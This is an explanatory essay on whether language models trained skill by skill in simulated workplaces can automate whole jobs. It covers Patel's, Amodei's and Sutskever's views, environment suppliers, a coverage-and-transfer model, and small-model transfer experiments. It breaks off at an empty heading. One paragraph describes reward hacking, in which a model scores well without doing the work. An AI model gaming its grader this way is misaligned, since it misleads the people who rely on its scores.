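# Can AI automate whole jobs if it is trained one skill at a time?

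## The claim and how models are trained for particular skills

AI developers teach language models to do office work largely by having them practise it. They build or buy simulated workplaces in which a model does tasks such as answering a customer's complaint or filling in a spreadsheet. An automatic grader scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Someone has to choose in advance which skills the model will practise. People in the field disagree about whether a model trained this way could take over a whole job or only the parts that someone thought to train it on.

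In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that it is not possible to "automate even a single job by just baking in some ...". He expects AI to be able to do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two, but doubts that developers will get there by training it on more and more individual skills. Others, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expect that practice on enough varied tasks will produce general ability, as training on enough varied text did.

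Patel's claim is about "pre-training" a model for a job only in the loose sense of training it before deployment. In the field, pre-training means the first of several training phases, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied collection. Mid-training continues the same exercise on selected material. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives its uses as bringing the model's knowledge up to a later date, deepening it in a chosen field and preparing the model for the training that follows. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the Patel whose claim is discussed here.) Then comes reinforcement learning, or RL, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

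Dwarkesh Patel's complaint is about mid-training and reinforcement learning. He writes that developers build skills into models through mid-training, and he also points to the companies that sell "RL environments", which are simulated workplaces. Mid-training and reinforcement learning are different phases, but treating them together does little harm because, as Kourabi and Patel report, developers keep records of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and use them in later training, including mid-training.

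### One environment, step by step

An RL environment is a simulated workplace or program that comes with tasks and an automatic grader. CoreCraft, which the data company Surge AI built, is a useful example because *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training loop.

The simulated firm is an online shop for computer parts, where the model works as a customer-support agent. The shop consists of more than 2,500 linked records (customers, orders, warranty policies, support tickets and so on) and 23 tools that let the model do things like search orders, process a return or check whether a computer's parts fit together. Surge's team left in some of the problems found in a real back office. Timestamps conflict, records have gaps, and searches cut off their results at a limit without indicating that more exist.

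Each task starts with a written instruction. In one task, a customer has ordered the parts for a computer, and the model must check whether they are compatible, recommend a replacement for any that aren't, and work out the new price. The software runs each task 16 times, and the attempts differ because a language model's output is partly random. Every attempt gets its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one doesn't affect another. An attempt ends when the model gives a final answer.

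A second language model then grades each answer against criteria that a human expert wrote for that task. These are narrow statements: for instance, that the answer should identify the power supply as too weak for the graphics card. The score is the share of criteria that the answer meets,

r = criteria met / criteria listed,

so an answer that meets four out of five scores 0.8. (When the team reports results it is stricter, and counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion.)

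The last step is to adjust the model using a method called group relative policy optimisation, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. Suppose the 16 attempts score 0.5 on average. The software changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the steps of an attempt that scored 0.8 become a little more likely and those of an attempt that scored 0.3 become a little less likely. The adjusted model then attempts more tasks. Surge's team used 1,000 tasks in this way and held back 150 for testing.

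This kind of training works by comparing a model's attempts at a task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores the same. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several said that a useful task needs a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, started with 10,000 tasks and kept about 2,000 after two filters, one of which removed tasks the model already solved reliably or never solved. A developer can therefore train a skill directly only if the model already succeeds at it occasionally, although practice on easier tasks may bring tasks it could not solve at first within reach.

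The grader is the other weak point, because a model can find ways to score well without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain questioned consistently named resistance to it as a top requirement. CoreCraft's grader checks only the final answer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that the start-up Plato also checks how the model reached its result and whether it followed the rules.

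### Who builds the environments, and who buys them

Mathematics and programming came first because a computer can check the answers. Barber and Denain found that office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, grew strongly after that. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing also sell them, and the AI developers build some in-house.

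The same analysts believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and that OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall. They report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train its ChatGPT Agent. A faithful replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000. At those rates, a set of 1,000 tasks, the number Surge trained on, would cost $200,000 to $2 million before computing costs.

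Total spending is much harder to estimate. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion on environments over the following year. People usually repeat that figure, but it was an amount under discussion, not money spent. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use suppliers. Wing expects spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still leave it well short of a billion. Wing has invested in the environment builder Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), so it has no obvious motive to guess low, though its estimate leaves out other kinds of supplier.

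Sales of training environments appear to be growing, though their size is harder to establish. Sacra, which estimates private companies' revenue, reports that the environment builder Fleet grew from $1 million in annualised revenue in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026. The second figure is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Mercor, which hires lawyers, bankers and scientists to produce training material, reached $2 billion in annualised gross revenue in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. That total covers all kinds of expert data, not only environments. Mercor has since moved further into environments. In July, Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* described its purchase of Deeptune, which had told Fortune (2026) about building hundreds of "training gyms" for leading developers.

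"Skill by skill" is a fair description of much of what these companies sell. In *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, Scale AI promises that every dataset in its catalogue addresses "a specific, measurable model weakness". Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* offers practice in investment banking, private equity and consulting work.

But suppliers have also begun to simulate entire firms. Scale AI's *RL Environments* lists a mobile-game studio with 51 employees and a history from 2023 to 2026, which the company reconstructed from a real studio's anonymised records. Turing invented a pillow manufacturer with salaries, performance reviews and office gossip, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic. Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. These settings are much richer than a copied website,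 but the model still practises a list of tasks in them. Scale AI gives the game studio "76+ scenarios", far fewer than the tasks 51 people do in three years.

Some suppliers share part of Patel's view of work, though not necessarily his conclusion. When Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, its co-chief executive Brendan Foody said that every job would need its own AI agents and that every company would need a way to train them on its own work (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Foody was making a sales pitch, but he was also predicting that AI will have to be trained separately for each job and each firm.

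### Tasks, skills and jobs

The argument depends on the difference between a task and a job, which the support agent at the computer-parts shop illustrates.

A task is a piece of work with its own goal and result, such as deciding whether a customer may return a graphics card and writing to tell her. A skill is an ability that serves many tasks of one kind, such as applying a returns policy to the dates on an order. A job is the changing collection of tasks, decisions and responsibilities that one worker holds over time. The support agent's job includes handling returns, but it also includes the week when a bad batch of power supplies brings in forty complaints that the help articles don't cover, and someone has to notice that the complaints share a cause and decide whom to tell.

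Skill-by-skill training means teaching a model chosen skills before release by having it practise them on purpose-built tasks. Its coverage of a job is the share of the job's tasks that belong to kinds the model trained on. This measure is rough because it depends on how broadly one defines each kind. If "answering customers" counts as one kind, a single environment covers nearly everything the agent does. A more useful rule counts a task as covered if the people or programs that produced the training tasks might also have produced that one. By this rule, returns are clearly covered, but the bad batch probably isn't.

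Developers test whether training has worked by giving the model held-out tasks, which come from the same source as the training tasks but weren't used in training. Transfer, by contrast, is a change in performance on a kind of task the model wasn't trained on, caused by training on other kinds. It can be negative, meaning that training on one kind of task makes the model worse at another.

### Four grades of generalisation

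A model generalises when it does well at a task it wasn't trained on, which is harder the more the task differs from those it was trained on. For the support agent, it helps to distinguish four levels of generalisation.

- *A new task of a trained kind.* Another customer writes to the same shop about a return, and the policy and the tools are the ones from training. Surge's 150 held-out tasks are of this sort, since a random draw separated them from the other 1,000.
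- *A new workplace or set of tools.* The model does support for a different retailer, with its own rules and software. Mehta and colleagues tried this with the retail part of τ²-Bench, another group's simulation of customer service.
- *A new occupation.* The model goes from support to bookkeeping, or to looking after servers. Toolathlon, a collection of 108 tasks across 32 programs on which Mehta's team also tested, leans in this direction, with tasks such as marking coursework and managing server software. A single task borrowed from another occupation is still a good deal less than the occupation.
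- *Improvement through experience on the job.* After a month at the shop the model handles its work better than on the first day. It has found out which of the shop's records are unreliable, say, and no longer makes the mistake that a supervisor corrected in the first week.

Mehta's team reported gains on held-out tasks, at the other retailer and on Toolathlon. None of these tests measures improvement through experience, and an environment like CoreCraft isn't set up to provide it. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the shop, and whatever the model learned in the last attempt is lost unless the developer trains it in. Models do adapt to instructions and examples in their current input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model that has just read the shop's handbook will follow it. On-the-job learning, which many people call continual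 learning, requires the improvement to last.

Patel says current models lack that last grade. He agrees that it makes sense to train models once, for everybody, to use common tools such as browsers fluently. But he says most jobs also need a great many skills specific to the company and the situation, and AI systems have no robust and efficient way to pick those up. He also suspects that models generalise poorly to new workplaces and new kinds of work. His claim about jobs requires only that the untrained part of the job be too large, or too different from the trained part, for transfer to handle, so it could hold even if models generalise to some extent.

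A little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Let c be coverage, p the model's success rate on tasks of trained kinds and q its success rate on the rest. The share of the job's tasks that it gets right is then

s = c × p + (1 − c) × q.

If an agent handles 40 tickets a day, with c at 90% and p at 95%, four of those tickets are of an untrained kind. The model gets about 88% of all tickets right if q is 30%, and about 94% if q is 80%. Patel could be wrong if developers push c close to 1, if broad training raises q from the start, or if the model learns on the job and q rises with experience. He thinks the first is impossible because a job's tasks differ from day to day, even for the same person. Amodei's side is relying mainly on the second.

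Measuring p is comparatively easy, but a job differs from most tests in q. Once a benchmark is public, a supplier can build practice tasks that resemble it, which brings the benchmark inside coverage. Scale AI advertises one set of office tasks as built for OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, though it says in its catalogue that it keeps its training data separate from the benchmarks' test items. From a high score after such practice, a buyer can learn a lot about how a model will handle new tasks of a trained kind, but rather little about how it will handle the bad batch of power supplies.

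## The argument from open-ended work, and the replies to it

Patel thinks no list of skills can automate a job because work is open-ended. Every day, he writes, people do a hundred things that take judgement and knowledge picked up at that workplace, and the hundred change from one day to the next. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. The tasks in a job vary from worker to worker, and from day to day for the same worker.
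2. No list of kinds of task that a developer draws up before release will therefore cover the whole job.
3. On the tasks that the list misses, a model neither does well enough by transfer from its training nor learns to do better at work.
4. A predefined set of skills therefore automates no job.

People can't practise all of a job in advance either. Nobody trained the new support agent at the computer-parts shop for the week of the bad power supplies. The shop hired her anyway, because she could apply what she knew to new problems and improve when someone corrected her. So the variety of work shows only that a model will meet tasks it hasn't practised. Whether those tasks keep it from doing the job depends on premise 3, which claims both that transfer isn't good enough and that models don't learn at work. The argument fails if either claim is false.

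Patel's main illustration of premise 3 comes from robotics. A person can learn within hours to do useful work with a robot arm by remote control, so Patel concludes that the limitation is in how robots learn, not in their hardware. Developers have to go into a thousand homes to record people picking up dishes and folding laundry. This is good evidence that models need far more examples of movement than people do. It's weaker evidence about office work, because a language model has already read a great deal about invoices and contracts before anyone trains it to handle them.

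Patel has also softened premise 1. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he wrote that the amount of thinking nobody could train for in advance depends on the job. He says some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for older technology to automate, while software engineers meet unfamiliar problems daily. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that one can't automate "even a single job" this way. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems.

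### A hundred tasks a day

How good would transfer have to be? The formula from the previous section gives some idea if one simplifies it. Assume that the model never fails at a task of a trained kind, and let t be its success rate on all other tasks. With coverage c, it gets any one task right with probability

c + (1 − c) × t.

If the tasks are independent, it gets through a hundred of them without a single failure with probability

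(c + (1 − c) × t)¹⁰⁰.

If coverage is 95%, then on an average day five of the hundred tasks are of a kind the AI wasn't trained on. The last column of the table is for the case where someone catches and fixes nine out of ten failures.

| Success rate on untrained kinds (t) | Average failures a day | Chance of a faultless day | Chance if nine in ten failures are repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
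| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |

The failure rate per task is (1 − c) × (1 − t), so a developer can improve these figures by raising either coverage (c) or t. At this coverage, the model needs a t of about 98% to have a 90% chance of a faultless day without repairs. If t stays at 50%, the developer has to raise coverage to about 99.8% to get the same chance. Learning at work would raise t. If t rose from 50% to 90% over a month, the chance of a faultless day would rise from 8% to 61%.

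The independence assumption matters a lot here. If nineteen days in twenty are routine and every task on the twentieth is unfamiliar, coverage is still 95% and a model with no transfer still fails at five tasks a day on average, but 95% of its days are faultless. The support agent's job is a bit like this, because the tickets about the bad batch of power supplies all arrive in one week. Failures can also occur together. If five unfamiliar tickets arrive each day and all depend on the same fact about the shop, the model gets either all five right or all five wrong, so a t of 0.5 gives a faultless day about half the time.

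The middle column also counts every error as final, a stricter standard than most employers apply. A person who gets each task right 99% of the time has a faultless day only 37% of the time, but usually she or a colleague notices the mistake and fixes it. With a model, it matters who catches the mistakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests teaching the model to pass anything unfamiliar to a supervisor, as firms teach their staff to do. That would prevent a lot of damage, but the supervisor would still do part of the job. To catch its own errors, the model has to recognise when it has done badly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, lists this among the things that models do worse than people.

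The table overstates the model's performance because it assumes the model always succeeds at tasks it was trained on, and nothing succeeds every time, even at familiar work. If the model gets 99% of its trained tasks right, the 61% in the bottom row falls to 23%.

### If models will soon learn on the job

Patel also puts a dilemma to people who expect general AI within a few years and at the same time welcome the growth of reinforcement learning. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, building skills into them beforehand is pointless. If they won't, general AI isn't near. (He means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.)

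"Pointless" seems too strong, partly because of timing. A skill that a developer trains into a model today earns money until the better learner arrives. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it looks, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Anthropic was discussing its large purchases of environments at around the same time. Those purchases are consistent with the predictions if even a year or two is long enough for the training to pay for itself.

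Teaching common tools once would also be cheaper, even for a model that could learn them at work. A firm that hires a thousand people needs each of them to know how to use a browser, but a developer can train one model and copy it. Patel accepts this for common tools, and in June 2026 he went further, writing that developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. The reply applies to skills that many workplaces share, but not to those that only one needs, such as telling cells apart on slides that a particular laboratory prepares in its own way.

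A model may also need practice before it can learn at work. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), sketches how this might work by the end of 2027. Reinforcement learning has produced an agent that can orient itself in an unfamiliar problem and try another approach when it gets stuck. The agent works alongside a person for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the training software updates the weights with what the agent learned. In this account, an agent has to be fairly competent before it can get useful experience, and its built-in skills supply that competence. This is a more favorable view of training environments than Patel took in December, when he called them pointless if a model that could learn on the job was coming.

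The other half of the dilemma holds only if general AI requires on-the-job learning, which Amodei doesn't accept. When Patel interviewed him in February 2026 for *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that broad training together with in-context learning, which he described as a weaker and shorter-lived kind of on-the-job learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

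Amodei's example was programming. He said engineers who use Anthropic's coding agent seldom complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the existing code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. Earlier in the interview, they had discussed a video editor, who learns over months what Patel and his audience like. Amodei expected a capable model to work this out from past interviews, the edit history, online comments and questions to the staff.

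So Amodei assumes that a model can read, or ask for, whatever it needs to know to do a job. Patel denies this in his latest essay on the subject, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He says AIs that can only leave themselves written notes between sessions won't do whole jobs as competently as people, just as no sequence of beginners could master the saxophone by reading earlier beginners' notes. The comparison is persuasive for a physical skill. It is harder to say how much of an accountant's or an editor's experience can't be written down, and the amount probably varies a good deal.

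Patel's claim has by this point narrowed to whole jobs, done as well as people do them. In a June 2025 essay, he guessed that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away, because models could do many subtasks but couldn't build up context. Even if that guess is right, a lot of employment could be lost to models that don't learn on the job.

### What developers spend money on

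Patel infers what developers believe from the trade in training environments. A model doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint to do AI research. If developers expected to automate research soon, and the automation of other work to follow from that, he argues, they wouldn't bother training models to make slides. Since they do, they seem to expect models to keep generalising poorly and learning little on the job.

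Patel quotes in full a passage by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who likens the practice to expert systems, older programs for which specialists wrote down their reasoning as rules. Today the specialists supply worked examples instead. Millidge's conclusion is milder than Patel's. He says the effort has moved him "slightly" towards expecting general AI later. In June 2026 Patel added details from job adverts by Mercor and Surge, which sought people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel reckons that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

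The purchases are decent evidence about present models, since nobody would pay lawyers to write practice filings if models already drafted them well by transfer from other work. They are much weaker evidence about what developers expect, because a developer could have several reasons to buy the same environment. It might want income from office customers now. Patel later named the automation of white-collar work and of AI research as two separate objectives, and the PowerPoint training serves the first whatever happens to the second. The developer might also want good test results on the day of release, as Ilya Sutskever suspects. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that researchers probably take inspiration for their environments from the public tests. Or the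 developer might want variety for its own sake, as Amodei says Anthropic does.

Spending on each additional skill would be more informative than total spending. If practice on many kinds of work makes a model good at new kinds, it should need far fewer practice tasks to learn its fiftieth office program than its fifth. Patel's figure of hundreds of experts per skill suggests that spending per skill is still high, but he gives no numbers showing how it has changed over time.

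### Automating AI research first

Some people who expect general AI soon agree that today's models learn poorly from experience, but think this won't matter for long. They expect developers to automate AI research first. A million copies of an automated researcher, which Patel calls an "automated Ilya" after Ilya Sutskever, would then find a better way for models to learn.

In December 2025 Patel found this very implausible. People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve it. But a researcher can build an ability into something else without having it, and the plan only requires faster research.

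Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had already made this case in a reply that Zvi reprints. In mid-2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person. Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028. They otherwise expected similar progress, and most of the difference came from Kokotajlo's belief that AI programmers would speed up the research. A reader replying to Patel's December essay gave an illustration. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and AI takes over nearly all programming in a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to between one and three.

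That is a speed-up of about five times. To achieve it, AI would have to take over at least four-fifths of the work, measured by the time it takes, because the work people still do at their old pace limits the overall speed-up. In February 2026 Amodei estimated the overall gain from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, which is far short of fivefold but up from about 5% six months earlier.

The plan also assumes that skills trained in beforehand are enough for all or most AI research. But AI research is itself open-ended work, so supporters of the plan need it to be an exception to Patel's argument. It might be one, since experiments run on computers and many of them give a clear score. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now believes "AI research will be end-to-end automated", though he calls this a reluctant view. Redwood Research's *AIs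 can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from an earlier 15%. But it expects the strongest progress on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Finding a new way for models to learn probably isn't that sort of task.

By June 2026 Patel was less dismissive. He described automated research as the developers' plan for jobs full of unfamiliar problems. He left for a later essay the question of whether AIs that learn so inefficiently could carry out that plan.

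Another possibility doesn't depend on a new learning method. The reader who replied to Patel imagines a large group of AIs that works for many customers, notices which skills it lacks, builds practice tasks for them and trains itself on those tasks. It might need a thousand times as many examples as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could still gather them sooner. This challenges premise 2, because the list of skills would grow as the work turned up new tasks instead of being fixed in advance. The reader concedes that this approach only works for things many copies can do at once, and that nobody could send a thousand copies to learn from a thousand different wars.

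### Whether breadth is enough

Amodei's main reply is that developers don't need to cover a job's tasks at all. He told Patel that "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill", and compared training on today's environments to the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models that OpenAI built while he worked there.

As Amodei remembers it, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting that kind of text didn't help much with other kinds. For GPT-2, the team collected a far more varied set of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to do things nobody had prepared it for. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a rough line to the numbers, as in linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from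 mathematics contests to programming and now to many other tasks. He also says that, across a wide variety of tasks, Anthropic sees each tenfold increase in training time improve performance by about the same amount.

The comparison answers one part of Patel's argument. Nobody at OpenAI had to put house prices on a list of skills, so a model won't necessarily fail at a skill just because it is missing from the list. But steady improvement on the tasks a model is trained on isn't evidence of transfer to other tasks. Amodei's case for transfer depends on practice tasks coming to cover the variety of work as well as web pages cover the variety of writing.

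OpenAI could collect existing web pages for pre-training, but someone has to design each environment for reinforcement learning. Sutskever regards this as a basic difference between the two kinds of training. In pre-training, developers took all the data they could get, and the models improved at more or less everything. Developers have to choose which reinforcement learning environments to build, and their choices may be narrow.

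Reinforcement learning also gives the model much less information than pre-training, where it gets feedback on every word it predicts. On a task graded pass or fail, the model may write a million tokens (words or pieces of words) before it receives a single grade. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that such long tasks provide less than one bit of information per million tokens, roughly a millionth of what pre-training provides. A grader with several criteria, like CoreCraft's, provides a little more. Training on a wide range of tasks therefore takes a lot of compute, though this doesn't rule out generalisation. Patel even sees an advantage in getting so little information, since training that changes the weights only slightly is less likely to overwrite what the model already knows.

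A harder problem is that some work doesn't fit into a training environment. Patel points out that the method needs tasks a model can repeat many times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but they can't each fight the same election or court case, or found the same business, and the result may take years to come in. For such work, Amodei's argument depends on transfer from tasks that developers can simulate to tasks that they can't. He says he already sees substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gives no figures, and he says he is least sure about the uncheckable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

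Sutskever is much more pessimistic about transfer. In an interview with Patel published on 25 November 2025, a week before Patel's own essay, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. He does not think evolution explains the whole difference between models and people. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but they also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them.

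He concludes that developers are aiming at the wrong goal. A person doesn't start out knowing every job, and he thinks a superintelligent AI needn't either. He imagines something like a brilliant 15-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error.

Amodei agrees that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter. He places pre-training somewhere between human learning and evolution, which gave people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to hold anything like a trained model. He adds that a head start wouldn't explain why models that have finished pre-training still need so many experts for each further skill. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 50,000 times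 as many at 10 trillion and a million times as many at 200 trillion.

These ratios measure how much data training takes. The calculation above depends instead on t, the success rate on untrained kinds of task once training is over, and a learner that needs a huge amount of data could still reach a high t after enough varied practice. Sutskever's claim is more relevant because it is about generalisation itself. But he supports it mostly with his example of the two students and with the contrast between high test scores and odd behaviour in use, such as a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another and then brings back the first. He measured nothing, and declined to say what he thinks the missing principle is. He and Amodei also run companies whose plans depend on their being right about this.

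By June 2026, Patel no longer treated the matter as settled, calling it "an open empirical question" whether training in enough environments would produce a general, human-like intelligence. He still leaned towards no, partly because Amodei had told him that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel reasoned that if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, practice on office tasks may not carry over to running a business. He allowed that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, because Amodei was explaining an engineering limit on the length of text a model can handle, which is only loosely related to how well its skills transfer between kinds of work.

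## Training experiments: do gains carry over to unseen tasks?

Amodei expects training on varied tasks to make a model better at tasks it wasn't trained on, but Sutskever doubts this. Researchers can test the idea on a small scale by training a model on one set of tasks and measuring how its scores on others change.

Researchers usually test the model on two sets of tasks, both before and after training. The first set is held-out tasks, which show whether the training worked at all. They can't show transfer, because they share the quirks of the training tasks. For example, a model that has learned that CoreCraft's search tool cuts off long lists can use this knowledge on the held-out tasks too. The second set therefore comes from benchmarks that somebody else built, with other tools and other graders. In the formula from the first section, the held-out tasks measure p, the success rate on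 trained kinds of work, and the outside benchmarks give some idea of q, the success rate on the rest.

A comparison of trained and untrained models is fair only if both use the same harness, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. A faulty harness can make a model score well below its ability. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that repairs to a harness raised one model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training, roughly as much as one pass through the training tasks would have added. Among other repairs, the engineers installed missing software and fixed a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked.

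### Small models trained in one environment

The most discouraging results come from Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Working at Meta, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in one of four text-only simulations at a time and tested it in the others. They ran each experiment three times. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that fits a customer's request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores by typing commands such as "open fridge". In SciWorld, the tasks are similar but harder, and take place in a laboratory.

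The original model almost never succeeded at WebShop, a shopping task, so the team trained it there briefly before taking the first set of scores. Further training in WebShop raised its success rate there from 34.4% to 58.0%, but its success rate in ALFWorld, which involves chores, fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training in Sokoban lowered the WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0%.

If success on every untrained task in a job fell as much as it did on ALFWorld, training on WebShop would lower the model's overall success rate unless shopping made up at least about 39% of the work.

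Earlier studies of training on mathematics gave mixed results. According to Liu and colleagues, Huan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's ability in other fields than training it to copy worked examples does. But in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 1.7 points and lowered scores in other fields by 0.3 points. Those lower scores stayed below their starting level, and the gap widened until the model had been through all the training problems once.

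Liu's team found that training in SciWorld and Sokoban preserved the most ability elsewhere, while training in ALFWorld preserved the least. The team noticed that the better environments give the model a lot of text to read at each step and take many steps to finish. A typical description of the situation is 3,114 characters long in Sokoban and 1,572 in ALFWorld. WebShop's descriptions are almost as long as Sokoban's, but its tasks need less planning. They took 34 steps on average, compared with 42 to 44 in the other three environments (a failed attempt counted as 50).

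Training in a more realistic environment didn't help the model with unseen tasks. In one version of the experiment, the model's success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, and to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, which closely resembles SciWorld. One possible reason is that a model can succeed at simple, realistic chores by learning which command usually comes next, and such shortcuts don't work elsewhere.

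The team accepts that four environments are too few to establish this pattern, so it tested one of the two properties directly. It added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, to the descriptions in about half the practice attempts. After WebShop training with this extra text, the model succeeded at 17.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 10.8% without it. Its Sokoban score fell slightly, from 12.8% to 11.0%, but most scores in unseen environments improved. The team didn't test longer planning in the same way because it couldn't lengthen the tasks without changing them.

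Written reasoning also helped gains carry over. Liu's team trained some models to act immediately and others to write out their reasoning before each action. After training on SciWorld, the model without reasoning had improved there almost as much as the one with it, by 17.5 points instead of 20.2. But in ALFWorld, which neither had trained on, it succeeded only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the model that reasoned. When models were trained on ALFWorld, the one without reasoning did slightly better there, 77% against 73%. There were exceptions, mostly in Sokoban, but a developer who looked only at held-out tasks from the training environment could easily have concluded that reasoning was a waste of computing time.

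The mid-training result from Liu's team is the most relevant to Patel's complaint. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained a second copy of the model to imitate recorded attempts at WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. This warm-up stood in for mid-training. The table gives success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained in | Tested in | Did the warm-up cover the test? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
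|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The warm-up protected the skills it covered, but performance on Sokoban, which it left out, went from a slight gain to a loss of about a third. If large models behave like this, a developer who builds in a list of skills would make those skills harder to lose and all other skills easier to lose, which would be a worse problem than the one Patel describes. But the evidence that other skills become easier to lose is a fall of four or five points in a single puzzle game, on a model much smaller than those companies use for office work.

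An independent team found less damage. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in five environments that included WebShop and ALFWorld. WebShop training raised the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.2% to 23.1% and lowered the larger model's from 26.6% to 24.1%, a much smaller loss than Liu's team measured. The average score in the other environments rose in eight of the ten training runs. But some individual scores fell sharply. For example, training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut the larger model's success rate in WebShop from 28.6% to 10.3%.

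The gains in other environments were also much smaller than the gains in the training environment. Averaged over the five runs, the smaller model improved by 51 points in the environment it trained in and by 3.3 points in the others. The larger model improved by 41 and 3.4 points, respectively. Within an environment, however, learning carried over very well. After the larger model practised only easy WebShop tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

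Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments one after another. The models learned each new environment while forgetting little of the earlier ones, and mixing the environments gave a better overall balance. So training one skill at a time doesn't have to destroy earlier skills, provided the developer trained those skills too.

### Larger models trained on office work

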